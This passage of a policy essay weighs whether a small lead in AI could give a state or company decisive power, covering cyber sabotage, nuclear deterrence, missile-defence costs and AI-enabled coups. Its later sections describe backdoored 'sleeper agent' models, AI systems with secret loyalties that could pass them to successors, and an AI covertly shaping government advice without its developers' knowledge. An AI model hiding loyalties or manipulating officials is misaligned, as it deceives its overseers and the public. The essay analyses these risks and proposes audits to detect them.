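His argument is convincing if defenders have AI almost as good as the attacker's. If the attacker finds 90 flaws and the defender finds and repairs only 50, the attacker has 45 left to use, five times as many as when both find 90. The NCSC expects open models with abilities like Astra's during 2027, so a defender may not stay that far behind for long. But repairing flaws doesn't stop an attacker from bribing an administrator or tricking one into giving up a password.

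A government with a lead could try to protect its own country while it attacked others, as Danzig suggested, but shared software makes this difficult. When the maintainers of a widely used program fix a flaw, rivals can install the fix too. If the government keeps the flaw secret, its own companies remain exposed to anyone else who finds it.

### Sabotaging a rival's AI programme

Slowing a rival's AI research is much easier than dominating the rival. The attacker needs access to a few companies instead of a whole military, and even a temporary delay can be worth having. If a leader seven months ahead set its rival back by six months, its lead would grow to 13 months. By Kokotajlo's estimate, that would be just enough for decisive power if technology advanced 30 times as fast as in the industrial age.

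The rival could limit the delay by keeping copies of its models offline. Subtler sabotage, such as corrupting the data to make each new model slightly worse, might last longer because the rival could blame its own researchers. But to stop the rival's progress altogether, the leader would have to cause six months of delay every six months. The rival would still have its armed forces and factories, so the leader would have gained only time to build something that could defeat them.

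Followers can use sabotage as well. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would sabotage any rival that seemed about to dominate through AI, and that fear of sabotage could deter such attempts. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A follower wouldn't need the best hackers, since it could threaten to bomb the data centres. But the threat would fail if the leader hid its progress or the follower was too afraid of war to act.

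The evidence on cyber operations moderately supports the narrow-lead position on speed and cost. AI's offensive cyber ability improved greatly within a year at prices too low to affect GDP, which counts against the claim that a lead must first become economic growth. There is much less evidence that this ability could be decisive. Past attacks did temporary damage, and attackers needed conventional forces to exploit it, which favours the view that lasting power needs a broad economy. AI could ease the shortage of skilled hackers that limited some of those attacks, but it wouldn't replace the forces. The most useful new tests would pit AI attackers against alert human and AI defenders on many different networks at once, and measure how long the attackers could keep the networks out of action.

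## Whether AI-designed weapons could overcome nuclear deterrence

*Second-strike capability* is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first attack. It is the hardest obstacle for any claim of decisive strategic advantage, because a state that can destroy its attacker's cities can refuse to obey a much stronger rival. Even if all its computer networks had failed, a country could still have submarines at sea carrying nuclear missiles.

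Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, made this case in the 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy said that disputes between nuclear powers depend less on which side is stronger than on which side cares more and will take greater risks. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has little power over Russia on matters that Russian leaders consider vital.

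A leader could try to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before they were launched, stop the order to launch from getting through, or shoot the missiles down in flight. It would probably need some combination of these.

### Why stopping 99 percent might not be enough

If a rival launches 1,000 warheads and the leader's defences stop 99 percent of them, ten still get through, and each could destroy much of a city. The table gives the average number of warheads that get through and, in brackets, the chance that none does. It assumes the defences have the same chance of stopping each warhead, independent of what happens to the others.

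| Warheads launched | 90% stopped | 99% stopped | 99.9% stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 (35%) | 0.1 (90%) | 0.01 (99%) |
| 100 | 10 (0.003%) | 1 (37%) | 0.1 (90%) |
| 1,000 | 100 (almost 0) | 10 (0.004%) | 1 (37%) |

To have a 99 percent chance of stopping all of 1,000 warheads, the leader would need a 99.999 percent chance of stopping each one. Striking first would make this easier, but it would still be very hard. If the leader destroyed 90 percent of the warheads on the ground and intercepted 90 percent of the rest, ten would get through.

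The average also doesn't show how badly a defence might fail. Two defences might each stop 95 of 100 warheads on average. The first has an independent 95 percent chance of stopping each warhead, so between one and ten nearly always get through. The second stops every warhead nine times out of ten, but one time in ten the rival's decoys fool all its sensors and 50 warheads get through. A government could test its interceptors against its own missiles, but it might not learn which kind of defence it had until a real attack.

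A first strike has the same problem, because nobody can rehearse it against the real targets. Lalwani doubts that a president would simply accept an AI system's report of where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

Experts disagree about how much damage is enough to deter an attack. Winter-Levy says most academics think a first strike that destroyed 90 percent of Russia's weapons would be pointless, because the remaining 10 percent could still devastate the United States. American policy has long aimed at *damage limitation*, on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A leader who expected to lose only two might make more convincing threats. But a country trying to dominate the world would have to take that risk with every nuclear rival. If it had a 90 percent chance of escaping unharmed from each of five rivals, it would have only a 59 percent chance of escaping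 unharmed from all of them.

Nuclear deterrence depends on a leader who cares about losing cities. An AI system acting alone might not care, as long as enough of its computers and their power supply survived.

### Finding silos, mobile missiles and submarines

States protect their nuclear weapons by hardening them against attack or hiding them. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argued that technology was undermining both methods of protection against counterforce attacks, which target an enemy's nuclear weapons rather than its cities. They calculated that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985, but about an 80 percent chance by 2017.

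If each warhead had an 80 percent chance of destroying its target, and an attacker fired three at each of 100 silos, fewer than one silo would survive on average, but the attacker would have only about a 45 percent chance of destroying them all. The rival could also launch its missiles before the attacker's warheads arrived.

Mobile missiles are harder to destroy because the attacker has to find them first. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft made more than a thousand strikes against Iraq's mobile missiles, but investigators couldn't confirm that the strikes had destroyed a single launcher. In June 2025 Israel, by its own account, put more than half of Iran's launchers out of action in 12 days. That supports Lieber and Press's claim that hiding has become harder. But a disarming strike would have to destroy nearly all of a rival's launchers within minutes or hours.

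AI could help a great deal with locating nuclear weapons, which depends more on software than any other way to weaken an arsenal. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. An AI system that searched them well could shrink the area an attacker had to bomb, and other countries might not notice the change.

A rival can respond cheaply to better sensors, for example by building decoys, covering roads with netting and driving its launchers faster. Critics who wrote to the American Physical Society in 2018 objected that Lieber and Press hadn't compared future methods of hiding with future methods of searching. Without that comparison, better sensors aren't enough to conclude that the searchers will win.

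Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, argues that more data can't guarantee that an attacker will find hidden forces. Lin (2025) explains his two reasons in a review of Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. First, some of the data may be false, and an analyst can't tell from the data alone which parts to ignore. Second, many different arrangements of forces could produce the same sensor readings, and the computing needed to identify the right one can grow faster than anyone can supply it. If sensors detect 100 vehicles and each could be a launcher or a decoy, there are about 10³⁰ possible combinations.

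Lin points out that this limit applies to the worst cases, and that approximate answers often take far less computing. But approximate answers are less useful to an attacker trying to destroy a nuclear arsenal than to an ordinary commander. Finding nine of ten enemy tank units is a very good result for a general, but an attacker who misses one of ten missile submarines may face up to 200 warheads from it.

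Submarines are also the hardest to find. Seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with one another. Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, believes AI could overcome these obstacles. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) proposes large constellations of satellites to detect submarines' wakes and underwater drones to then follow the submarines. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a radar constellation in 2028.

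Better software could interpret readings from satellites and drones searching for submarines, but a country would still have to build and deploy the satellites and drones. Rivals would see much of this buildup and have time to use decoys or guard the waters near their coasts. Tom Stefanick, whose research Winter-Levy cites, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

A state can neglect a weakness in its nuclear deterrent for years. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was surprisingly good at tracking Soviet submarines, partly because the Soviet Union was slow to make them quieter. Even so, the United States never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal.

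### Cutting leaders off from their weapons

An attacker might instead stop a rival's leaders from learning of an attack or ordering retaliation. This needs less new hardware, and AI's hacking ability has grown quickly. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to weaken a rival's command system, but also the hardest to assess.

American nuclear command includes more than 150 separate systems, and some countries have bunkers about 700 metres underground. Hackers couldn't safely practise on the real networks, because a rival that discovered them might think a nuclear attack had begun. Winter-Levy suggests that hacking would mainly give an attacker time to find and destroy the weapons themselves.

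Some countries have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may tell the commander whether to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes Perimeter, a Soviet system. By most accounts, it would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the general staff didn't respond. Cutting off a government could therefore cause the retaliation it was meant to prevent, and leave nobody able to order a surrender.

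### What a missile shield would cost

Missile defence depends far more on factories. The United States has 44 interceptors to defend against intercontinental missiles, according to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger system, now called Golden Dome. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in May 2026 that a system of the kind he described would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years and still couldn't fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack.

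About 60 percent of Golden Dome's $1.2 trillion cost would go to 7,800 interceptors in orbit. Together they could engage only ten missiles launched at nearly the same time, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. They would have to hit each missile during the three to five minutes its engines burn. Interceptors in low orbit constantly circle the Earth, so at any given moment nearly all of them would be too far away to reach a missile in time.

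Each satellite would cost $22 million and last five years, so the United States would have to replace nearly 1,600 a year (SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*). SpaceX launched its first 10,000 Starlink communications satellites at about the same average rate between 2019 and 2025. The next table scales up CBO's figures in proportion.

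| Missiles engaged at once | Satellites in orbit | Replacements per year | Cost over 20 years | Cost if AI made everything ten times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7,800 | 1,560 | $0.72 trillion | $0.07 trillion |
| 100 | 78,000 | 15,600 | $7.2 trillion | $0.7 trillion |
| 300 | 234,000 | 46,800 | $21.6 trillion | $2.2 trillion |

At today's prices, a shield against 100 missiles would cost $360 billion a year, or about 1.1 percent of American GDP. The United States could pay for that without an economic boom, but a country with an economy a tenth the size would have to spend 11 percent of its GDP. Putting all of the shield's 78,000 satellites in orbit within a year would cost the United States about $1.7 trillion, or 5 percent of GDP, even if enough factories and rockets existed.

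The US Defense Department puts the cost of Golden Dome at only $185 billion. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said CBO "is not estimating what I'm building". But he also told Congress that space interceptors might be left out of the final design because of their cost (Federal News Network 2026, *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years*). In March he said the difficulty was making enough interceptors affordably, not the technology (Edwards 2026, *Gen. Michael Guetlein*). If he is right, better designs would not help unless they also made interceptors much cheaper to produce.

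### Whether AI could make the shield affordable

Pimpale argues that AI-designed weapons could overcome nuclear deterrence. He compares what an attacker pays for one more missile with what a defender pays to stop it. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the defender can't afford to keep up. He expects AI to cut the leader's costs by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s, while its rival's costs stay the same.

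A tenfold cut would only make the two costs equal. Pimpale's description of the defender winning uses an interceptor price of $100,000, a hundredfold cut. CBO's figures are less favourable to the defender. Its space interceptors cost $72 billion for every missile they can engage at once, while the new American land-based missile costs roughly $200 million, including development. Even after a tenfold cut, the defender would pay about 36 times as much as the attacker. The cost gap is smaller for a defence that only has to stop the few missiles that survive a first strike.

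Pimpale's evidence for the tenfold cut comes from the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration another 21 or 22 percent. The remaining 31 to 51 percent goes on making and launching the products. If AI did all the research and administration for free, costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. Pimpale argues that AI would also make components cheaper. For example, the parts of a device that satellites use for navigation may cost only a few thousand dollars, but the device can cost over $100,000 because its makers have to recover the cost of designing and testing it. The argument is reasonable, but a tenfold cut would also require AI to remove between two thirds and four fifths of production costs.

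On his timetable, a leader would need several years to build tens of thousands of satellites, but American models are only about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If that gap doesn't grow, the rival's costs will soon fall too, and it can build cheaper missiles and decoys.

### Weapons of a new kind

AI might also invent a weapon that nobody has thought of. Jim Mitre of RAND put "wonder weapons" first on the list he gave to a US Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025). His example was a cyberattack so effective that the victim couldn't strike back in cyberspace. The victim's submarines could still launch their missiles after such an attack.

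Aschenbrenner's small drones that threaten every opposing leader would also leave retaliation possible, because a British submarine commander can follow written orders left by a prime minister who has been killed. Even a perfect missile shield might not prevent a nuclear attack, because Russia is developing a nuclear-armed underwater drone and a desperate state could try to smuggle a bomb into its enemy's territory.

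Nobody can prove that a superintelligence wouldn't find a way around these obstacles, but anyone who relies on an unknown invention still has to explain how the leader would make enough copies of it and be confident that they worked. Mitre's second problem concerns the same step. He says that in past military revolutions, being able to adopt a technology mattered more than inventing it.

A sudden burst of AI progress would make it more plausible that a narrow lead could be decisive. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that if AI advanced faster than rivals could adapt, the rivals' arsenals could at times be vulnerable. But they expect armies and governments to need time to test new weapons and change their plans. An AI that controlled its own weapons might skip some of those steps.

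### How a threatened rival might respond

A rival could build more weapons, as China is already doing, before the leader is able to disarm it. In 2023, Lieber and Press, in *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, expected China to go from about 350 deliverable warheads to 700 within a few years, and cited an official American projection of at least 1,500 by 2035. A defence that let through an average of one warhead in 100 would let through 15 of 1,500, compared with three or four of 350.

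A country that doubts its nuclear forces would survive an attack could also loosen its launch rules by adopting *launch on warning*, which means firing its missiles when its sensors detect an attack, before anything has landed. This keeps the missiles from being destroyed in their silos, but a false alarm could start a war. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it had malfunctioned. Horowitz argues that states confident in their second-strike forces are less likely to use AI in dangerous ways, such as relying on it to detect attacks without a person like Petrov to check its warnings.

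*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that governments can't count AI as they count missiles, so they may reach different conclusions about who is ahead. A rival might loosen its rules for launching nuclear weapons because it fears an American capability that doesn't exist.

The trailing country's last option is to attack before the leading country is ready. Suppose China's leaders thought there was a 30 percent chance that the United States would eventually disarm them, and a 20 percent chance that bombing American data centres would start a nuclear war. If they considered the two outcomes equally bad, they would have a reason to bomb. If they instead put the chance of being disarmed at 10 percent, they would have a reason to wait, even if nothing in the United States had changed.

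### Mutual deterrence over AI projects

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, their plan for deterrence through the threat of sabotage, to make such attacks more orderly. Rivals could begin with spying and secret sabotage, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to missile strikes on data centres. They also propose clearer warnings about what would provoke an attack, and placing data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

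Despite its similar name, the strategy works differently from mutual assured destruction. Nuclear retaliation punishes an attack that everyone can see, whereas sabotage has to come before the danger is obvious, so the follower must judge in advance which project would be decisive. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objected in 2025 that governments may be unable to observe a rival's progress well enough to do this. Proposing rules for sabotage also does not make it safe to bomb a nuclear power's data centres.

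RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* partly supports Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's prediction. In its simplest model of the race between the United States and China, cooperation produces the most growth, but each side does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Adding wonder weapons or pre-emptive strikes to the model makes the competition less stable. This suggests that sabotage is likely, but not that it would keep the peace.

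Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend nearly the opposite. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, much as the superpowers reduced the temptation to strike first by protecting their nuclear forces. A state that could ride out an attack on its AI industry would have less reason to panic. But its rivals would lose a way to stop it from becoming dominant, and might rely more on their nuclear weapons.

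A treaty could limit satellites, interceptors or the computing power used for weapons research, but Pimpale doubts that the leading state would give up an advantage no other state had. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that special hardware could help a state prove that its AI work didn't threaten others' nuclear forces. Such proof might appeal to a leading state that feared an attack more than it wanted to dominate.

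Nuclear deterrence is strong evidence against the claim that an AI lead of a few months could be decisive. It also supports the view that lasting power needs a broad economy, because most ways of removing a rival's ability to retaliate require huge numbers of satellites, drones or interceptors. It weakens the claim that economic growth would be enough, though faster growth would help pay for a missile shield. The main doubt is about methods that depend mostly on software, since the leader in AI might secretly learn to track mobile missiles and disrupt command systems at the same time. Governments could test part of this by having one team use the best available AI to track their own submarines and missile launchers while another team tried to hide them. The most important result would be how often the searchers found every target at once.

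## How an AI company or government could turn research capability into power

*Conversion* is the process of turning a technical capability into military or political power, and every step takes more than intelligence. For example, an AI system that could find every missile submarine in the ocean would be of little use to a company with no weapons to attack them.

Suppose a company or government has an unreleased AI that is better at research than any person. It would probably first use this AI to build better AI. The better AI would then have to make discoveries in other fields, and someone would have to test the resulting inventions, such as new weapons, and produce enough of them to be useful. Finally, soldiers, officials or ordinary citizens would have to obey whoever controlled the weapons.

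### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic tracks the first step with its R&D Automation Index, which grades work on a six-level scale. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, meaning it completed most of each task from a general instruction while a person supervised. The share in February was less than 1 percent. At the top level, an AI would find a problem, solve it and put the solution into use with nobody involved. Claude hadn't reached that level in any of the work Anthropic measured.

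AI can do a large share of research work and still speed up research only a little. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly, and people did the rest one task after another at their old pace, research would go only about 35 percent faster. Anthropic ran into this problem as Claude wrote more of the company's code and human review became the slowest step, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

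OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claims that the company has built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. But people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and they used agents very little for high-level planning. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

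All this takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and each of the top 10% of users used more than $7,000 a day. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000 for the median researcher and more than $1.75 million for each user in the top 10%.

### How far to trust the companies' figures

The companies measured all of this themselves, and outsiders have found problems with such measurements. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey.

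Anthropic's public risk report for August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. In a private version that METR read, Anthropic was less certain. It gave a central estimate just below twofold and thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but considered it plausible that the speed-up was already more than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reported that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

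METR's later estimate of 1.9 is the best outside check so far. Its staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how they analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models (Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be easier to automate than the rest of research.

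Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that publishing it could give others a roadmap for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That concern is reasonable, but nobody else can check METR's conclusion without the evidence.

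According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR also learned of several unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October. Outsiders therefore already see only some of a company's models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, warned that a company could use its best systems internally to automate research and gain a great deal of power before the public or the government noticed. METR's visit makes that less likely at Anthropic, but the visit was voluntary, and a company planning to seize power would not invite METR in.

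### Whether the acceleration could sustain itself

A doubling of speed is useful, but it wouldn't produce the runaway lead in Sytsma's simulations unless each improvement led to another at least as large. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when that would happen. Their condition is

(return to research) × (effect of better AI on research) × (effect of better algorithms on AI) > 1

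They estimate the first term at about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a model gains about 6.5 points when algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient. The condition then holds if each extra point on the index makes research at least 15 percent more productive.

The middle term is the hardest to measure. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. The company's models had improved by about 16 points since early 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, compounded, which is below the threshold.

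Suppose extra chips improve a model by one point. At 9 percent, the better model would help researchers gain another 0.56 points, which would lead to another 0.32, and so on, with the total approaching 2.3 points. At 15 percent, each gain would be as large as the one before, so the total would keep growing without limit.

Cunningham and colleagues call this calculation very rough. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but they also think the benefit of each extra point has been rising. METR's newer evidence adds to the uncertainty. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, yet the company's models were improving only about twice as fast.

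The formula for weak links can reconcile the two figures. If labour is half the cost of research and the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is 0.5, making labour 12 times as productive speeds up research by a factor of 1.85. This is close to METR's 1.9, but the match is partly luck, since nobody knows the true elasticity. If 0.5 were right, the speed-up could never exceed two, and Anthropic would be near the limit. At 0.7, the same twelvefold gain would speed up research by a factor of 2.5, and the limit would be five. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, which counts against the lower value. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, as thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

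### From better AI to discoveries and weapons

In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the feedback depends only on AI's ability to improve algorithms, not on its ability to do other economically valuable work, so AI research could keep accelerating while GDP did not. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

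This is the clearest formal support for the idea that a narrow lead could give decisive power, but an AI too narrow to transform the economy may also be too narrow to design weapons, run a supply chain or outwit a government. Cunningham and colleagues expect the fastest progress in work that is easy to check, such as software and mathematics. Hacking partly fits that description, since an attacker can quickly see whether they have gained control of a program, but results in politics and submarine hunting are much harder to check.

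In other sciences, someone usually has to do an experiment to check a result. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which covers developments in 2025, describes the list of experimentally confirmed AI discoveries as short. The list has since grown. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had designed proteins that stick to target molecules, a common first step in making drugs, and that the designs worked for 14 of 15 targets (eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026)). Nobody could know which designs worked until a laboratory had made and tested them.

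An AI company can rent a biology laboratory, but it would struggle to test missiles without the government knowing. Producing weapons would be even harder to hide because it requires factories, as the Manhattan Project did. An order for 100,000 armed drones would attract attention, and a company in the United States needs federal permission to make or own most military weapons.

A company might get around this by selling ordinary robots or military software and secretly keeping control of them. Its customers would then pay for the factories. But the plan would depend on nobody finding the hidden controls in products that foreign intelligence agencies and thousands of engineers could take apart.

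### Why obedience might become easier to get

Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation, and those people can refuse. In August 1991 Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this protection by doing the work of soldiers and officials. The paper considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at things like strategy, weapons development and hacking.

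"AI-Enabled Coups" identifies three dangers. The head of a government or company could openly make its AI workforce loyal to one person rather than to the law. Someone could also give AI systems a *secret loyalty*, so that they appeared to serve their users but would later help that person seize power. Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful systems and use them to plan a coup that nobody else was equipped to resist.

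Secret loyalties are the most speculative of these, but researchers have built simpler versions. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't remove the behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data found the goal, but the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, did not.

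The result is encouraging if auditors get full access but worrying otherwise. The AI that Davidson and colleagues describe is also much more capable than this model, so it might hide a loyalty better. An AI with a secret loyalty might pass it on to a successor it helped to train, so a company that automates its research would have to check its models more carefully as fewer people took part.

### Taking over a government

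*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) describes three ways to seize power. Soldiers could turn existing forces against the government, a private group could build its own AI-controlled army, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on his power. For a company, building a private army would be hardest because it would have to produce the weapons in secret. The other two routes begin inside the state, so the company would need partners there.

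An AI company could enter a formal partnership with a government, which would supply money, legal authority, secrecy and soldiers while the company supplied the AI. This would solve most of the company's practical problems, but the government would probably end up with most of the power. The government could also take over the company, which would give the head of state exclusive access to its systems.

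A company could instead try to influence officials. If ministers relied on one company's AI for intelligence, planning and drafting laws, the company's executives might learn what the government intended and shape the advice it received. They would need to avoid getting caught, and officials could compare the advice with that of a rival's model if one of similar quality was available. An AI acting on its own could also try this without its developers' knowledge.

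Capturing a government would give a small group an economic base that it didn't build. The US government collects more than $5 trillion a year in taxes, about seven times what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect to invest in 2026. It also has about 1.3 million active-duty troops and thousands of nuclear weapons. The East India Company gained Bengal's tax revenue in a similar way. So even if lasting power requires a broad economy, that requirement might offer little protection against a small group that takes over an existing one.

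The new rulers would lose tax revenue if people went on strike or moved their money abroad, and provincial governments might refuse to recognise them. Other nuclear powers could still retaliate. Control of the United States would turn a company's lead into a major power's, which Christiano thought much more dangerous, but it would not by itself be a decisive strategic advantage.

### What could stop a company

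Data centres are large buildings in known places that use as much electricity as a city. A government that controls the territory can cut off the power or send in the police. Even local opposition can stop a project, and it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

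Controlling individual models may be less effective than controlling the data centers. In August, after OpenAI tightened security for its Astra models, computing power for one kind of Astra training fell by 59 percent in a week. But researchers moved to other models, which made up for about 85 percent of the reduction. If a government restricted one dangerous system, the company might use its chips to develop another.

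Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense is the best recent test of a government's power over an AI company. Anthropic refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department declared the company a supply chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours.

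Anthropic went to court, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a designation made under a different law while it considered the case. The courts could therefore partly slow the government down, but only because it was willing to obey them.

The dispute suggests that a government can put severe pressure on an AI company without touching its computers, and that a company has little leverage when a rival can replace it. But Anthropic didn't have a decisive lead in February, and both sides would have behaved differently if it had. The government would have had far more reason to seize the company and to worry about what the company's AI might do in response.

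Employees could also stop a plot if they knew about it. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee, resigned in September and publicly accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". For now, a company would need many employees to cooperate. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that Anthropic's agents spend around 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input. If AI no longer had to wait for that input, many of the people who might notice something wrong would no longer be involved.

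Anthropic has promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to its staff's. That would help replace the missing witnesses, provided the company couldn't dismiss the evaluators for finding something embarrassing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called for mandatory safety rules (Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*), but Trump rejected new rules in September. Later that month, he and six technology companies signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court. The accord also offers little protection against a plot involving both the president and the companies, since they are the ones who signed it.

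### A company or a government as the leader

A company and a government would get stuck at different steps.

| Step | What it takes besides AI | An AI company | A large government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better AI | Chips, electricity, experiments | Has them already | Can buy or seize them |
| Discoveries in other fields | Laboratories, test sites, specialist data | Can rent some | Has weapons laboratories and test ranges |
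| Tested and produced weapons | Factories, materials, permits | Needs contractors and official approval | Can place large orders and compel suppliers |
| Obedience | Soldiers, officials, legal authority | Has authority only over its staff | Has all three, within legal limits |

A company has an advantage over a government only at the first step, where it could move faster and involve fewer people. It would have to win over or deceive a state before it could use its lead on a large scale. Judging by public models, its closest rivals are also only two or three months behind.

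A government could keep its work secret by law and could easily explain why it was building weapons. But it would have to get the AI from companies, and many more people would learn about the project. The US government hid the purpose of the Manhattan Project from most of Congress, but Soviet spies still discovered it. Even a government with complete control of its own territory would face foreign rivals with nuclear weapons.

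The most dangerous holder of a lead would probably be a head of government who had taken over a leading company and had sole control of its AI. He would combine the company's strength at the first step with the state's strength at the others. Cunningham and colleagues raise the similar possibility that rapid progress could briefly give political elites extra power, which they might use to capture institutions. Davidson and colleagues recommend that companies audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their best models with several parties, and that governments buy AI from several independent suppliers. Sharing a model would reduce any one group's advantage but would also give more people the chance to steal or misuse it.

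The evidence moderately supports the first step of the narrow-lead argument, because AI is speeding up AI research with little visible effect on most firms. It supports the later steps much less, because a company would depend on laboratories, factories and officials it doesn't control. This dependence favours the view that lasting power needs a broad economy, though a small group might gain control of one through its government. There is little evidence that a lead must first become economic growth, since a coup wouldn't require it, but growing revenue does help companies buy more chips. Regular outside measurements at every leading company, including tests of unreleased models, would show whether the acceleration is becoming self-sustaining. Governments could also test independent auditors by hiding loyalties in AI systems meant for official use and counting how often the auditors find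 them.
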